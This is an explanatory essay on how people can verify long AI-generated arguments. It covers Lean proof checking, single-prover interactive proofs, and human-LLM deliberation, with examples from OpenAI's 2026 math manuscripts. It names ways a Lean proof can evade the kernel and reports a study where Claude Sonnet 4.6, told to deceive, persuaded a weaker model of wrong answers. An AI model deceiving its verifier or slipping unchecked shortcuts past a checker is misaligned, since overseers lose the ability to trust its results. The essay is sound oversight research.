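In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so readers don't have to judge the steps themselves. Apart from bugs in the kernel, the risk of error doesn't grow with each step, so a proof of a million steps is as reliable as one of ten. It also doesn't matter whether an AI system that writes the proof is honest, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow.

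A Lean proof can get around the kernel's checks in a few ways. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post about an earlier set of results from OpenAI, lists added axioms, a shortcut that tells Lean to accept a claim without proof, and another that relies on compiled code the kernel doesn't check. Software can search for all three.

#### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

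Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Together these are about 2% of the manuscripts, but the share with errors may be higher because mathematicians had barely begun to check the rest. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae credits outside experts.

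Lean would reject a step with the wrong sign, so such an error can survive only in a part of the argument that nobody has formalised or in the formal statement itself. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae. He is concerned about the proofs that lack Lean verification, which are more than half.

#### When the statement is wrong

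The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that a company never makes a loss, and writes in Lean that revenue minus costs is at least zero. If they declare both quantities as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean has no negative result to return, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0. The statement is then true of every company, and Lean will accept the proof even if the company makes a loss, with revenue of 3 and costs of 5.

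A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof. This saves a lot of reading when a short statement has a long proof, but less when the statement depends on pages of new definitions. The reader also has to understand the informal claim well enough to compare it with the formal statement. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found the October paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. A debate might help, because an opponent could look for a case, like the company with costs of 5, in which the formal and informal statements differ.

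### One prover and no opponent

Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes human judgement, so Lean can't do it. Debate handles such questions by having two models compete. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, at least one of them truthful, and ask when a single model is enough.

Chen and colleagues build on interactive proofs, in which a single untrusted prover answers the questions of a much weaker verifier. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had shown that no such proof can work for every computation that consults a black box such as human judgement. If the result depends on every human answer, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore look for special cases where such a proof does work, and find two.

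The first is a robust computation, whose result stays the same if a small share of the human answers changes. Suppose a literature review uses 10,000 human judgements, and its conclusion would stay the same if any 5% of them were wrong. If Alice's conclusion is false, more than 500 of the answers she reports must be wrong. A verifier who picks 45 of the questions at random and puts them to people has at least a 90% chance of finding a wrong answer. Checking 45 questions would still be enough if the review used a million judgements.

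Alice could also cheat by changing the questions when later ones depend on earlier answers, as when the first judgements decide which studies the review examines next. To prevent this, the protocol requires her to commit to her whole record at the start by sending a checksum, a short value computed from it, and then to prove that each question the verifier looks at follows from the earlier answers. In the basic version, the number of questions put to people grows with the number of stages of dependent questions. A cryptographic version avoids this growth but is secure only against a prover with limited computing power.

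In the second case, the answers of a closed box follow a simple algebraic formula, and one question is enough. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a prover who describes the wrong line is wrong at every point except perhaps one, and a random check will almost certainly expose the lie. The same is true of polynomials of low degree. Human judgement follows no known formula of this kind. Mathematicians can extend a database into a polynomial, but calculating the polynomial's value at a random point generally involves the whole database, so the verifier needs someone trustworthy to calculate it.

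Li and colleagues point out that robustness is a special case of the low sensitivity that newer debate protocols require. Both conditions exclude fragile arguments, which a single mistake would overturn. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't need robustness when human answers are fixed, because Bob can point to one wrong answer among 10,000. Removing the opponent therefore means giving up fragile arguments.

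### A person who asks the questions

In these proofs, the verifier is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* replaces it with a person who has limited time and sometimes gets a check wrong. The person repeatedly chooses a detail to check, and the AI supplies whatever the check requires. The claim must stay the same throughout. The person rejects it if any check fails or time runs out.

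Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and let c be a lower limit on the chance that the person performs it correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated risk of accepting a false claim. If the limits are right, the risk stays at or below δ however cleverly the AI adapts its answers. For the person to accept true claims reliably, the AI must also answer adequately.

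For example, someone can check the product of two matrices (large tables of numbers) without redoing the multiplication. They multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and see if the results match. Each check catches a wrong product at least half the time, whatever the size of the matrices, so q is 1/2. If the person performs 99% of checks correctly, requiring five passed checks reduces the risk of accepting a wrong product to about 3%. A correct product has at least a 95% chance of passing all five, assuming the AI always answers well. If the person performs only 90% correctly, keeping the risk below 5% takes six checks, and a correct product's minimum chance of passing them all falls to 53%.

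The method works much less well when a flaw may be in only one place. The paper gives the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, one of which might be that no speaker has two sessions at once. If one requirement fails, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it. If the person checking is right 90% of the time, reducing the risk of missing the flaw to 5% takes more than 300 passed checks, which is more work than going through all 100 requirements once. The same problem arises in a long deduction with one false step.

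The limits also have to come from the task. The conference organiser writes the list of requirements before talking to the AI, so that its answers can't change what gets checked. The organiser can ask follow-up questions about suspicious entries, but each round has to keep a fixed chance of checking a random item from the list. Few informal arguments come with such a complete list. As with Lean, the guarantee covers only the formalised version of the claim.

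The paper reports no trials with people. In its simulations, one model questioned another freely, without checks that had a known chance of exposing an error. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, it convinced the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6% of cases, or 9% when it knew that its questioner was a smaller model. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet was not told to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones. A judge gains little from asking questions if it doesn't know enough to choose good ones or assess the replies.

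Small checks may also be harder for people than they look. The paper cites 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This is a concern for debate too, because a protocol that narrows the dispute leaves the judge with a single step to check.

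### What each design needs

| Design | Main requirement | What people still have to do | Effect of a longer argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement resolution | Two honest models | Settle any remaining dispute | Not tested |
| Criticism of criticism | Critics that don't all miss the same flaws | Mark enough proofs to train the critics | The critics have more to read |
| Proof assistant | A formal language | Check that the formal statement says what they mean | More computation, with no loss of reliability |
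| Interactive proof with one prover | A robust argument, or answers that follow a simple formula | Answer a few questions | No more questions, if the argument stays equally robust and has no more stages |
| Deliberation | A judge who can ask questions and perform checks with a known chance of exposing an error | Perform every check | More checks, if a single bad step can be anywhere |

A long argument may need several of these methods. In the report on free school breakfasts, a proof assistant could verify that the program computes the averages correctly, and ordinary software could compare the published figure with the program's output. Random checks would suit the attendance data if a few wrong entries wouldn't change the conclusion. But the claim that nothing else explains the rise in attendance has no obvious formal version, and nobody can write a complete list of alternative explanations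 to sample from. An opponent who knows the city and wants to win has a better chance of finding an explanation Alice left out.
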